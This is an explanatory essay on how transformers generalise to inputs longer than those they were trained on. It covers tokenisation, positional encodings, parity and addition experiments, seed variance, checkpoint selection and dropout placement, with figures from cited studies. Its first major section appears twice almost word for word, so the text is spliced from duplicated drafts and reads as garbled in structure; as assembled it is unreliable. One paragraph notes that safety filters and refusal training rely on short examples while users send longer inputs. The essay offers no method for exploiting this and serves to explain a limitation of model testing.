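# Testing Transformers Beyond Their Training Lengths, and What the Tests Say About Safety

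## What length generalisation is and how it is tested

Length generalisation is a model's ability to maintain its performance on inputs longer than any in its training data. Most research on it concerns transformers, the neural network design behind nearly all current large language models, and much of it began with failures. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, trained a small transformer on additions of up to seven digits. It did well at those lengths but could not add eight-digit numbers, although the method children learn at school is the same for both.

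Length generalisation matters because long examples are scarce. Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, plotted the lengths of proofs in a public archive of formal mathematics and of solutions in a collection of mathematics problems. In both, the number of examples falls quickly as length grows. Training on long examples is also slow and uses a lot of memory, as Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) note in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*. Developers therefore have good reason to train mostly on short examples and hope that the skill carries over to longer ones.

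### Tokens, attention and position

Before a transformer processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. The splits differ between models. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) compared how language models of the time split numbers. Llama and PaLM gave every digit its own token, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split long numbers into chunks of three digits.

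The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention is the operation that moves information between positions. For position i it computes a weighted average of vectors from the positions up to and including i:

output_i = Σ_{j ≤ i} a_ij · v_j

Here v_j is the vector that position j contributes. The weights a_ij are never negative, add up to 1, and depend on how well the content at position j matches a query computed at position i.

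The formula doesn't fix the number of positions, so the same trained network can process eight tokens or eight thousand. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) argue that this makes length generalisation at least possible, because a model that happens to learn a procedure that is correct at every length will keep working on sequences longer than those it was trained on. In their first example, they trained a transformer to count from one number up to another in sequences of up to 50 numbers, and it then counted through sequences of 100 almost perfectly.

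A weighted average takes no account of order, so most transformers have a positional encoding, which supplies each token's place in the sequence. An absolute encoding attaches a vector to each place. If the model learns those vectors in training, as GPT-3 did, places beyond the last one trained have no vector. A relative encoding uses the distance between two tokens, and longer inputs contain distances that never occurred in training. Some transformers have no positional encoding but can still detect order, because each position attends only to itself and earlier ones.

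It is less clear than it first seemed which positional encoding scheme is best for length generalisation. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared five schemes on ten tasks and ranked the transformer without any encoding first. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) tried nine in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* and found none that worked across tasks. A result about length generalisation therefore applies to a particular task and encoding, and may not hold if either changes.

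### Four things called length

People use "length" for at least four quantities. A single sum, 128 + 367 = 495, which Lee and colleagues use as an example, is enough to show how they differ.

For the addition 128 + 367, the problem size, meaning the number of units in the task instance, is three digits per number. The length in input tokens depends on the tokenizer. Lee and colleagues gave each character its own token, so "128+367=" is eight tokens long. Under the GPT-4 scheme, the two numbers would take two tokens instead of six. The addition has three reasoning steps, one per column: 8 + 7 = 15, which gives 5 and a carry of 1; 2 + 6 + 1 = 9; and 1 + 3 = 4. The number of output tokens depends on how much of this working the model has to write down. Lee and colleagues trained on four formats and counted the tokens a three-digit addition needs in each.

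| Format | What the model writes | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 495 | 8 | 5 |
| Reversed | 594, units digit first | 9 | 6 |
| Simplified scratchpad | The digit and carry for each column, then the answer | 23 | 41 |
| Detailed scratchpad | Every intermediate state in full, then the answer | 23 | 258 |

(The counts include markers such as line breaks, and the scratchpad prompts also contain the words "Input" and "Target".)

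The sum is the same in every row, but the output grows about fiftyfold. In the plain format, the network writes the hundreds digit first. That digit depends on any carry from the lower columns, so the network has to compute the whole sum internally before it writes anything. With a scratchpad, it can write out each column's result and use it in the next step.

Problems of the same size can also require different numbers of steps. For example, 111 + 222 and 555 + 445 are both three-digit sums with the same number of input characters. The first involves no carrying, but in the second a carry runs through all three columns, which creates a longer chain of dependent steps.

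An input with more tokens isn't necessarily harder. Singh and Strouse asked GPT-3.5 to add numbers of seven to nine digits, with eight solved examples in the prompt. They wrote the numbers either plainly or with commas every three digits from the right. The commas made the prompt longer, but accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% because the chunks of the two numbers now lined up with those of the answer. When they lengthened the prompt with extra spaces instead, accuracy did not recover. The models date from March 2023, so the percentages shouldn't be taken as current, but the experiment shows that token count alone may have little to do with difficulty.

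Studies can measure length in different units, so it helps to check the unit before comparing two of them. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), for example, measures the size of a binary addition by the number of digits in each operand, so an instance of "length 20" contains 40 digits before the answer begins.

### The standard experiment

Researchers choose a task for which a program can generate instances of any size with correct answers, such as adding numbers, copying a list, sorting, or checking whether brackets balance. They set a maximum training size, N, and train a model on random instances of sizes up to N (the training range). They then test the model on new instances of sizes up to several times N (the test range) and plot accuracy against size.

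Test instances drawn from the same range and mix as the training data are in-distribution, and instances from outside it, here those larger than N, are out-of-distribution. Tests usually include both, because a low score beyond N is hard to interpret unless the model also scores well up to N. For answers longer than one token, the usual score is exact-match accuracy, the share of answers that are correct in every token, so one wrong digit in a hundred-digit answer makes the whole answer wrong.

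In the general set-up of Kazemnejad and colleagues, a function λ assigns each instance a length, which may be a token count or a depth of reasoning. Models train on instances up to a threshold L (λ ≤ L) and are tested for generalisation on longer ones (λ > L). In most of their experiments, L was 20 and the test sizes went up to 40.

Extrapolation distance is how far a test length lies beyond the longest training length, usually given as the ratio of the two. A model trained on lengths up to 20 and tested at 40 has an extrapolation distance of 2. For addition, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, reported earlier results between 1.0 and 1.5 and reached 2.5 themselves, training on up to 40 digits and testing on 100. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, reached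 6, from 20 digits to 120, with an encoding that marks each digit's place within its own number.

Altabaa and colleagues recently ran an unusually thorough version of this test. They trained small transformers on sizes 8 to 32 and tested them up to 256, eight times the largest training size. They used three model sizes, nine positional encodings and five random seeds (independent training runs) for each combination. Some of their tasks have only two possible answers, so guessing is right half the time. For most tasks, they therefore rescaled accuracy as (a − b)/(1 − b), where a is the raw accuracy and b is the accuracy of guessing. On a yes-or-no task, a raw 60% becomes 20%. A task passed if at least one trained model stayed above 90% on this scale at every size tested. I think this rule is generous, but by my count only six of the sixteen tasks they graded passed.

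## What length generalisation is and how it is tested

Length generalisation is a model's ability to maintain its performance on inputs longer than any in its training data. Most research on it concerns transformers, the neural network design behind nearly all current large language models, and much of that research began with failures. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on additions of up to seven digits. It did well at those lengths but could not add eight-digit numbers, even though the method children learn at school is the same for both.

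Length generalisation matters because long training examples are scarce. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) plotted the lengths of proofs in a public archive of formal mathematics and of solutions in a collection of mathematics problems, and in both, examples quickly became rarer as length increased. Training on long examples is also slow and uses a lot of memory, as Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) note in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*. Developers therefore have good reason to train mostly on short examples and hope that the skill carries over to longer ones.

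### Tokens, attention and position

Before a transformer processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Different models split text differently. Singh and Strouse (2024) compared how language models of the time split numbers in *Tokenization counts*. Llama and PaLM gave every digit its own token, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split long numbers into chunks of three digits.

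The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention is the operation that moves information between positions. For position i it computes a weighted average of vectors from the positions up to and including i:

output_i = Σ_{j ≤ i} a_ij · v_j

Here v_j is the vector that position j contributes. The weights a_ij are never negative, add up to 1, and depend on how well the content at position j matches a query computed at position i.

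The formula does not fix the number of positions, so the same trained network can process eight tokens or eight thousand. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) argue in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* that this makes length generalisation at least possible, because a model that happens to learn a procedure that is correct at every length will keep working past its training data. In their first example, counting from one number up to another, a transformer trained on sequences of length up to 50 handled sequences of length 100 almost perfectly.

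Attention takes a weighted average over tokens, which ignores their order, so most transformers have a positional encoding that supplies each token's place in the sequence. An absolute encoding assigns a vector to each position. If the model learns these vectors in training, as GPT-3 did, positions beyond the last one trained have no vector. A relative encoding uses the distance between two tokens, but longer inputs contain distances that never occurred in training. Transformers without a positional encoding can still pick up order, because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions.

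The best positional encoding scheme for length generalisation is less clear than it first seemed. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared five schemes on ten tasks and ranked the transformer without any encoding first. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, tried nine and found none that worked across tasks. A result about length generalisation therefore applies to a particular combination of task and encoding, and may not hold if either changes.

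### Four things called length

People use "length" for at least four quantities. The sum 128 + 367 = 495, an example from Lee and colleagues, is enough to distinguish them.

The problem size of 128+367, meaning the number of units in the task instance, is three digits per number. Its length in input tokens depends on the tokenizer. Lee and colleagues gave each character its own token, so "128+367=" takes eight tokens; the GPT-4 tokenizer would use two tokens for the two numbers instead of six. The sum takes three reasoning steps, one per column: 8 + 7 = 15, which gives 5 and carries 1; 2 + 6 + 1 = 9; and 1 + 3 = 4. The number of output tokens depends on how much of this working the model has to write down. Lee and colleagues trained on four formats and counted the tokens a three-digit addition needs in each.

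| Format | What the model writes | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 495 | 8 | 5 |
| Reversed | 594, units digit first | 9 | 6 |
| Simplified scratchpad | The digit and carry for each column, then the answer | 23 | 41 |
| Detailed scratchpad | Every intermediate state in full, then the answer | 23 | 258 |

Every row shows the same sum, but the output grows about fiftyfold. In the plain format, the first digit of the output is the hundreds digit, which depends on any carry from the lower columns, so the network has to work out the whole sum internally before it writes anything. With a scratchpad, it can write out the work for each column and use that to continue.

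Problems of the same size can also require different numbers of dependent steps. Both 111 + 222 and 555 + 445 are three-digit sums with the same input length, but the first involves no carrying, while the second has a carry through all three columns and so a longer chain of steps that depend on one another.

An input with more tokens isn't necessarily harder, either. Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers, with eight solved examples in the prompt, and wrote the numbers either plainly or with commas every three digits from the right. The commas lengthened the prompt but raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8%, apparently because the chunks of the two numbers now lined up with those of the answer. Lengthening the prompt with extra spaces instead did not produce the same gain. The model dates from March 2023 and the percentages are long out of date, but the experiment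 shows that token count alone may have little to do with difficulty.

It helps to check how two studies measure length before comparing them. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), for example, measures the size of a binary addition by the number of digits in each operand, so a problem of "length 20" contains 40 digits before the answer begins.

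### The standard experiment

Researchers choose a task for which a program can generate instances of any size with correct answers, such as adding numbers, copying a list, sorting, or checking whether brackets balance. They set a largest training size, N, and train a model on random instances of sizes up to N, called the training range. They then test the model on new instances of sizes up to several times N, called the test range, and plot accuracy against size.

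Test instances drawn from the same range and mix as the training data are in-distribution. Instances from outside it, here those larger than N, are out-of-distribution. Tests usually include both, because a low score beyond N means little unless the model scores high below N. Answers longer than one token are usually scored by exact-match accuracy, the share of answers with every token correct, so one wrong digit in a hundred-digit answer makes the whole answer wrong.

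Kazemnejad and colleagues define the set-up using a function λ that assigns each instance a length, which may be a token count or a depth of reasoning. The model trains on instances with λ ≤ L, where L is a chosen threshold, and is tested for generalisation on those with λ > L. In most of their experiments, L was 20 and the test sizes went up to 40.

The extrapolation distance is how far a test length lies beyond the longest training length, usually given as a ratio. If the longest training length is 20 and the test length is 40, the distance is 2. For addition, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (*Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, 2024) reported that earlier work had reached distances of 1.0 to 1.5. They reached 2.5, training on up to 40 digits and testing on 100. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (*Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, 2024) later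 reached 6, from 20 digits to 120, with an encoding that marks each digit's place within its own number.

In a recent and unusually thorough test, Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers on sizes 8 to 32 and tested them up to 256, eight times the largest training size. They used three model sizes and nine positional encodings, with five random seeds (separate training runs) for each combination. Some tasks have only two possible answers, so a model can get half of them right by guessing. To correct for guessing, they rescaled accuracy on most tasks as (a − b)/(1 − b), where a is the raw accuracy and b is the accuracy of guessing. On a yes-or-no task with even odds, a raw 60% becomes 20%. A task passed if at least one trained model stayed above 90% at every size tested. This rule is generous, since one good run out of 135 is enough, yet only six of the sixteen graded tasks passed.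 Transformers could decide whether a string held more ones than zeros at eight times the training length, but they could not do binary addition.

These curves can show the effect of length only if the model does well at the lengths it trained on. In the same study, small transformers failed even at those lengths on parity, the task of saying whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. With strings of eight bits and 65,536 training examples, accuracy on the training examples themselves was between 49.7% and 59.1%, little better than chance.

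### Parity and variable assignment in 2022

Kazemnejad and colleagues took their set-up from Anil and colleagues, who also used parity but tested large pretrained models, which did learn the task within the training range. Anil and colleagues' second task was variable assignment, in which the model reads a short Python program that sets or changes a true-or-false variable on each line, then gives the final value of one variable. Both tasks have an obvious solution that works at any length, which is to go from left to right, or line by line, and keep track of the current state.

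They fine-tuned (trained further, on the task alone) four versions of the language model LaMDA, with between 244 million and 64 billion parameters. For parity, the main text lists training strings of 10 to 21 bits, but an appendix lists 3 to 20. The test strings had 3 to 40 bits. For variable assignment, the training programs ranged in size from 3 to 8 and the test programs from 3 to 19. Accuracy was perfect or nearly so within the training range and fell rapidly beyond it. The largest model, with about 260 times as many parameters as the smallest, failed in much the same way.

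To find out how bad the failure was, they also trained a model on programs with shuffled lines. Shuffling destroys the order of execution, so this model could only use superficial regularities in the text. Beyond the training range, it did about as well as the models trained on unshuffled programs.

Another of their experiments helps show which kind of length matters. They kept every parity string at 30 bits and varied only the number of ones, training on 10 to 20 and testing on 1 to 30. Accuracy was 100% for counts in the training range but fell to chance outside it, even though the input never got longer. The models failed on strings with fewer ones than in training as well as on strings with more. Anil and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had learned to count the ones and look up the answer for each count, a shortcut that doesn't help with new counts. Variable assignment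 gave similar results, in that programs with more lines than any in training caused little trouble as long as the longest chain of dependent variables was no longer than in training.

Researchers concluded in 2022 that fine-tuned transformers learn shortcuts tied to their training lengths, and that making the models larger does not fix this, at least up to about 100 billion parameters. Training the models to write out their steps did not fix it either. Showing a large pretrained model a few short worked solutions in the prompt did help, and the model could then track a coin through as many as 20 flips with fair accuracy.

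Later work qualified the general verdict by showing that transformers can extrapolate a long way on some tasks, even when trained from scratch, if the task, the format and the positional encoding suit one another. But failures persist. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026), models trained only on final answers score within 0.04 of chance at twice their longest training length, on a scale where chance is 0. Theorists, meanwhile, have turned to how long the training inputs need to be. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) gave the first quantitative answers in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) add in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* that lengthening the training examples can be exponentially more efficient than collecting more of them.

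A curve that drops beyond N does not show what causes the drop. Longer problems may be harder, in which case a model trained at that length would also do worse on them, or they may be unfamiliar. Telling these apart requires a comparison with a model trained at the longer length. The curve also does not show what the drop means for safety. Filters that screen for harmful requests, and the training that leads a model to refuse them, also rely on examples of limited length, and people use the systems on longer inputs.

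## Why good results at training lengths do not predict results at longer ones

A model that gets every short test question right may have learned the intended procedure, or a different one that gives the same answers on short inputs. Both procedures get the same score on a test confined to training lengths, so the score can't be used to predict what the model will do with a longer input.

### Rival procedures for the same data

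Suppose a model trains on strings of up to ten bits and has to say whether each contains an even or an odd number of ones. At least three procedures get all of these strings right:

- Running state: start with "even" and switch at every one.
- Count table: count the ones and look the count up in a table with entries for 0 to 10. If the count isn't in the table, answer "even".
- First ten bits: keep a running state, but stop after the tenth bit.

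There are only 2,046 strings of one to ten bits, so a tester could try every one of them, and each procedure would still score 100%. A larger test at the same lengths wouldn't help. On random strings of more than ten bits, the expected accuracies come apart:

| Procedure | Up to 10 bits | 11 bits | 15 bits | 20 bits | 40 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running state | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
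| Count table | 100% | 99.95% | 95.5% | 75% | 50.03% |
| First ten bits | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The first-ten-bits procedure is right only when the remaining bits contain an even number of ones, which happens half the time, so its accuracy drops to chance as soon as strings exceed ten bits. The count table fails more slowly. At 11 bits it gets only the string of all ones wrong. By 40 bits nearly every string contains more than ten ones, so the table almost always gives "even" and is right about half the time. A test that went only a bit or two past the training range would probably miss this failure.

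There are far more than three such procedures. There are 2^2048 ways to label the 2,048 strings of 11 bits "even" or "odd", and for each of them there is a procedure that is correct on every string of up to ten bits. Training would never find most of these procedures, but they all fit the short data. Which one a model learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning its tendency to learn some of the fitting procedures rather than others.

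Even if learning favours simple procedures, a transformer may not learn the running state. That procedure is the simplest of the three for a programmer, who can write a loop. But a standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, each of which processes all positions in parallel, so counting may well be easier for it than looping.

### Shortcut solutions

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, worked this idea out for finite automata, machines that read one symbol at a time and move between a fixed number of states. Parity needs an automaton with two states. A transformer that ran an automaton step by step on T symbols would need about T layers. They call a solution a shortcut if the number of layers grows more slowly than T. They proved that every finite automaton has a shortcut in which the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of T, and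 that for many automata it need not grow at all.

One layer is enough to compute parity. Attention can give equal weight to all the positions so far, which yields the share of ones. Combined with the position, this share gives the number of ones. The feed-forward part of the layer, which processes each position separately, then turns this number into "even" or "odd".

A shortcut in this sense can be exactly right at length T, but the network may learn only part of it. A standard feed-forward layer has no built-in way to tell odd counts from even ones, so it has to learn the answer for each count, and it gets no training on counts that are missing from the data.

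Liu and colleagues trained transformers on 19 automata with sequences of 100 symbols. They used at most a million sequences per model, a tiny fraction of those possible, so memorising whole sequences could not have worked. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs scored above 99% on new sequences. For parity, they also varied the share of ones in the test strings. Accuracy fell as the share moved away from the 50% used in training, and the errors occurred on strings whose number of ones had been rare in training. Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer strings.

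This agrees with what Anil and colleagues found with 30-bit strings. Neither experiment proves that the networks count, since other internal procedures might fail in the same places. Liu and colleagues shifted the position numbers at random during training, so that training covered every position in the longer test strings. Accuracy improved but remained imperfect, so unfamiliar positions cannot be the whole explanation.

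The task can be learned in a way that extends to longer strings. An LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a fixed-size state, stayed at 100%. So did a transformer that wrote out its intermediate states and had a built-in bias toward attending to recent tokens.

### Four models with the same perfect score

*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent comparison. Five entities each start with a ball of a different colour. Pairs of entities swap balls, and the model has to identify who holds which ball at the end. The models trained on sequences of 2 to 10 swaps and received no feedback on the intermediate states.

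Jung and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with seven separate layers to a recurrent transformer, which applies a single layer once for each swap in the problem. Over the training lengths, the two use about the same amount of computation. They also varied the recurrent model's input, writing each swap as either one token or a short sentence, with or without absolute positional encodings. Four of the resulting models scored 100% on new problems of 2 to 10 swaps. The scores below are exact-match accuracies, averaged over three training runs.

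| Model | Each swap written as | Positional encoding | 2–10 swaps | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | One token | None | 100% | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| Seven layers | One token | None | 100% | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| Recurrent | One token | Absolute | 100% | 18.0% | 0.0% |
| Recurrent | A sentence | Absolute | 100% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

The first column of scores gives no reason to prefer any of these models over the others, but at 11 to 19 swaps, one model is right nine times in ten and another is almost never right.

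A small, constant chance of error per swap can't explain the models' scores on longer problems, so something else must have changed beyond ten swaps. The short test had 500 problems with about six swaps each, or roughly 3,000 swaps, and each model solved every problem in every run. If a model made one error per 3,000 swaps, it would still solve more than 99% of problems with 19 swaps. Even the best of the four models scores well below that.

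The models in the first two rows do different amounts of computation. At 19 swaps, the recurrent model runs its layer 19 times, while the ordinary transformer has only seven layers and may have run out of computation. But more layers helped only a little, as a wider transformer with twelve layers reached 38.1% at 11 to 19 swaps and stayed at 0.0% beyond 20. The three recurrent models all repeat their layer once per swap, yet their scores range from 90.6% to 0.3%, so lack of computation can't explain the differences between them. Measuring how much of each drop comes from longer problems being harder would require a model trained at the longer length.

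For recurrent models too, a near-perfect score just outside the training range is a poor guide to accuracy at greater lengths. The best recurrent model, which was wider and repeated a block of four layers, scored 99.4% at 11 to 19 swaps, 35.1% at 20 to 40, and close to zero at 40 to 80. For a similar model with a block of two layers, running the block 25% more often at test time raised accuracy at 20 to 40 swaps from 20.0% to 29.4%, but running it three times as often gave only 24.4%.

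### The same model trained again

The models in that comparison differ in design, but results on addition suggest that even knowing which designs can extrapolate wouldn't be enough to make the usual tests reliable. Zhou and colleagues trained their best design ten times on numbers of up to 40 digits, keeping the order of the training data the same and changing only the random seed that sets the network's initial weights. All ten runs reached a training loss close to zero and perfect accuracy at the training lengths, but their accuracy varied widely on longer numbers. The best run got more than 98% of 100-digit additions right, and two runs got almost none.

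They then combined three sets of initial weights with five orders of the training data. Changing only the order could make a large difference to results at longer lengths, although some sets of initial weights gave good results with almost any order. The researchers compared these sets to lucky lottery tickets. Scores at training lengths were all the same, so nobody could have used them to identify the better weights.

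Extrapolation also varied within a single run. Zhou and colleagues repeatedly tested their models during training on 30-digit additions, which were within the training range, and on much longer ones. Accuracy at 30 digits reached nearly 100% early and stayed there. Accuracy on the longer additions kept changing, and with some positional encodings it jumped suddenly. These runs are a counterexample to earlier work suggesting that in-distribution loss reliably predicts out-of-distribution performance.

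The swap experiments show a similar spread. Jung and colleagues trained one recurrent design with a six-layer block three times, changing only the random seed, and the runs scored 29.4%, 17.8% and 10.8% at 20 to 40 swaps.

The extrapolation distance of 2.5 that Zhou and colleagues reported for addition comes from the best of their ten runs, and the pass rule of Altabaa and colleagues likewise required only one successful run. Such results show that a design can extrapolate, but not that the next model trained to the same design will. The people who train that model have to test it on longer inputs to find out.

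### Training for longer and choosing a checkpoint

During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and often keep the one that does best on held-out data. If the held-out data have the same lengths as the training data, the choice among checkpoints that do about equally well doesn't take into account how well they extrapolate to longer inputs. It can even favor checkpoints that extrapolate worse, because extrapolation sometimes declines as training goes on.

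In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 400 million parameters on inputs of about 2,000 tokens and tested them during training on inputs of about 4,000 to 8,000. One model used weight decay, a common technique that pulls a network's weights towards zero. Its performance on the longer inputs peaked between 12,000 and 28,000 of the 80,000 training steps and then got worse. Without weight decay, the peak came later, at 44,000 steps, and the best score on RULER, a benchmark of long-context tasks, was 55% higher. But by the end of training, that score had fallen to almost half its maximum. Vasylenko and colleagues describe this as overfitting to length, since the model keeps fitting its training distribution while its results outside it get worse.

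Dropout, another regularisation technique meant to stop a network from fitting its training data too closely, reduced the problem. At each training step, it sets a random selection of the numbers passing through the network to zero and enlarges the rest to keep the average the same. The best dropout model had a slightly higher prediction loss than the others on inputs of up to 2K tokens and a lower loss on longer ones. A developer who chose by loss at the training length would therefore have rejected the model that extrapolated best.

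The same conflict appears in a larger model. Vasylenko and colleagues took SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, at a stage when it had trained on inputs of 4K tokens. They restricted some of its attention layers to the most recent 4K tokens and trained it on another billion tokens at the same length, with different kinds of regularisation. These are the resulting RULER scores:

| Regularisation in the further training | 4K tokens | 8K tokens | 16K tokens |
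|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| None | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Dropout, usual placement | 76.1 | 22.5 | 2.1 |
| Dropout, after normalisation | 74.1 | 50.6 | 40.2 |
| Dropout, after normalisation and with variance correction | 77.8 | 54.3 | 44.1 |

(All dropout models in the table use p = 0.3.)

The two models that scored best at 4K, the training length, scored worst at 8K. On an easier test, finding one fact hidden in a long text, all five models scored 100 at 4K. At 8K, the two models without dropout scored 0, while both models with dropout after normalisation still scored 100. Dropout lowered the RULER score at 4K by about six to nine points, so a developer who was certain that no input would exceed 4K tokens would do better without it.

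The placement of dropout matters because of normalisation, a step that divides the vector entering each layer by its typical size. In the usual arrangement, dropout comes before this step. Setting some numbers to zero and enlarging the others leaves the average unchanged but increases the typical size, so normalisation then shrinks the vector too much. Vasylenko and colleagues calculate that, if the average isn't zero, it shrinks during training by a factor of about

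1 / √(1 + r · p/(1 − p))

where r is the mean square of the part of the vector that dropout acts on, divided by the mean square of the whole. With p = 0.3 and r = 0.5, the factor is about 0.91. Dropout is off when people use the model, so each layer then receives inputs whose average is about 10% larger than in training. Applying dropout after normalisation removes this mismatch in the average. It still leaves the numbers more spread out in training than in use, which is what the variance correction in the last row of the table addresses.

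Zhou and colleagues had found that a dropout rate of 0.2 severely harmed length generalisation in their addition experiments, while moderately strong weight decay helped a little. Vasylenko and colleagues attribute the dropout result to where the dropout was placed. That is plausible, but the two studies also differ in task, model size and positional encoding, and placement doesn't explain why they disagree about weight decay. Longer training isn't always harmful either, since accuracy on long sums generally rose during training with the encoding that worked best for addition. Regularisation clearly affects extrapolation, but there is no general rule yet about which kind to use or when to stop training.

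### How much one length teaches about another

A model's final score at training lengths is a poor predictor of how it will do on longer inputs, but the amount of data it needed to reach that score may be a better one. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* reports on more than 200,000 training runs with small models. Most of the runs were on modular addition, where the model adds up a sequence of numbers and gives the remainder after division by m. With m = 2 this is parity. For each set-up, the researchers looked for the smallest training set from which a model could learn the task. They tried three learning rates and five seeds for each size, and counted a size as sufficient if at least one of the 15 runs succeeded.

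They used these figures to calculate what they call the sharing factor:

κ = (N₂ + N₃ + … + N_L) / N_joint

N₂ is the number of examples needed by a model that handles only sequences of length 2, N₃ the number for length 3, and so on up to the longest length, L. N_joint is the number needed by one model that handles all these lengths. If κ is well above 1, the joint model needs far fewer examples than the separate models combined, so examples of one length must be helping it learn others. A value near 1 suggests that the joint model learns each length more or less from scratch. If κ is below 1, the joint model needs more examples than the separate models combined.

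Transformers learned to add up to ten numbers modulo 5, writing out their running totals after reading the input (chain of thought). About 30 examples were enough to learn length 10 alone, and 33 to learn length 5 alone, but learning lengths 2 to 10 together took about 1,100. One model trained on all nine lengths needed more than three times as many examples as nine separate models combined, a sharing factor of 0.28.

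One possible reason is that a fixed length allows a shortcut. To write the next running total, the model has to find the next input number. If every sequence has ten numbers, that number is always the same distance back, but the distance changes with the sequence length. Each single-length model can learn its own distance, while the joint model has to work out which one applies. If so, the single-length solutions are rival procedures of the kind described above, each of which works perfectly at one length and fails at others.

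Another part of the experiment suggests that a transformer can train on every available short input and still fail on slightly longer ones. The training set was filled in order of length, with longer sequences added only after the shorter ones ran out. For parity on up to ten bits, with a fifth of the strings held back for testing, about 816 training strings have nine bits or fewer. The chain-of-thought transformer needed 824 examples, so it seems to have had all the shorter strings and still needed a handful of ten-bit strings before it could handle ten bits. When the training set mixed all lengths evenly, 198 examples were enough. An LSTM that saw only final answers needed nine examples in the shortest-first arrangement, none longer than three bits, although that was the best of 15 runs.

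The sharing factor tracked length generalisation closely. Where it was well above 1, the models also did well at twice their longest training length. Where it was 1 or less, they failed, and this was the case for transformers in every format. Transformers built like Llama 3 and Pythia, two more recent families of language models, had similar sharing factors.

The same LSTM succeeded or failed at longer lengths depending on its output format, which suggests that the difference between transformers and recurrent networks is not the whole explanation. When the LSTM gave the running total after each input number, its sharing factor was far above 1. After training on addition modulo 5 up to length 10, it scored 1.00 at length 20, on a scale where chance is 0. When it had to read the whole sequence before writing out all the totals, its sharing factor was about 1 and it scored 0.01. Still, this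 is a correlation across a few combinations of model and format on two kinds of synthetic task. Measuring the factor also takes hundreds of training runs, so for a large language model, testing directly on long inputs would take far less compute.

### Can one simply train on every length?

If the training data covered every length that users will ever need, nobody would have to rely on extrapolation. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* raises this objection itself and accepts it in principle. Its answer is that nobody knows in advance how much data would be enough, and that for transformers the amount grows with length. These are the smallest training sets that worked for parity, with lengths mixed evenly:

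| Model and training format | Up to 5 bits | Up to 10 | Up to 20 | Up to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, final answer only | 37 | 549 | Not learned | Not learned |
| Transformer, running state given at each bit | 27 | 313 | 2,000 | 11,700 |
| Transformer, chain of thought | 36 | 198 | 744 | 1,000 |
| LSTM, final answer only | 16 | 21 | 64 | 54 |
| LSTM, running state given at each bit | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

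A transformer trained only on final answers never learned parity on inputs of up to 20 bits, even with the largest training set tested. When it received the running state at each bit, the number of training examples it needed rose more than four-hundredfold between 5 and 30 bits. Larger moduli required even more examples. In the same format, addition modulo 5 on sequences of up to 20 numbers took about 2 million.

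The answer is weaker with chain of thought. A thousand examples is not many for 30 bits, and the number needed for addition modulo 5 stayed at about 1,700 between lengths 20 and 30. Training on every length may be quite feasible when developers can supply worked steps and know the greatest length in advance. Worked steps are harder to get when a system learns from the outcome of a long series of actions, which is the paper's main concern. Long examples of any kind are also scarce. The paper's tasks are tiny and artificial, so its figures don't show how much data a real application would need.

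Training may not need to cover every length. In the addition experiments of Zhou and colleagues, models trained on up to 10 digits didn't generalise beyond 10. Those trained on up to 20 digits reached 25, those trained on up to 30 reached 45, and those trained on up to 40 reached 100. Longer training examples may rule out more of the procedures that work only on short inputs, and theorists have begun to calculate how long the examples must be for simple classes of tasks. But the person training the model would still need to test it beyond the training range to find out whether the examples had been long enough.

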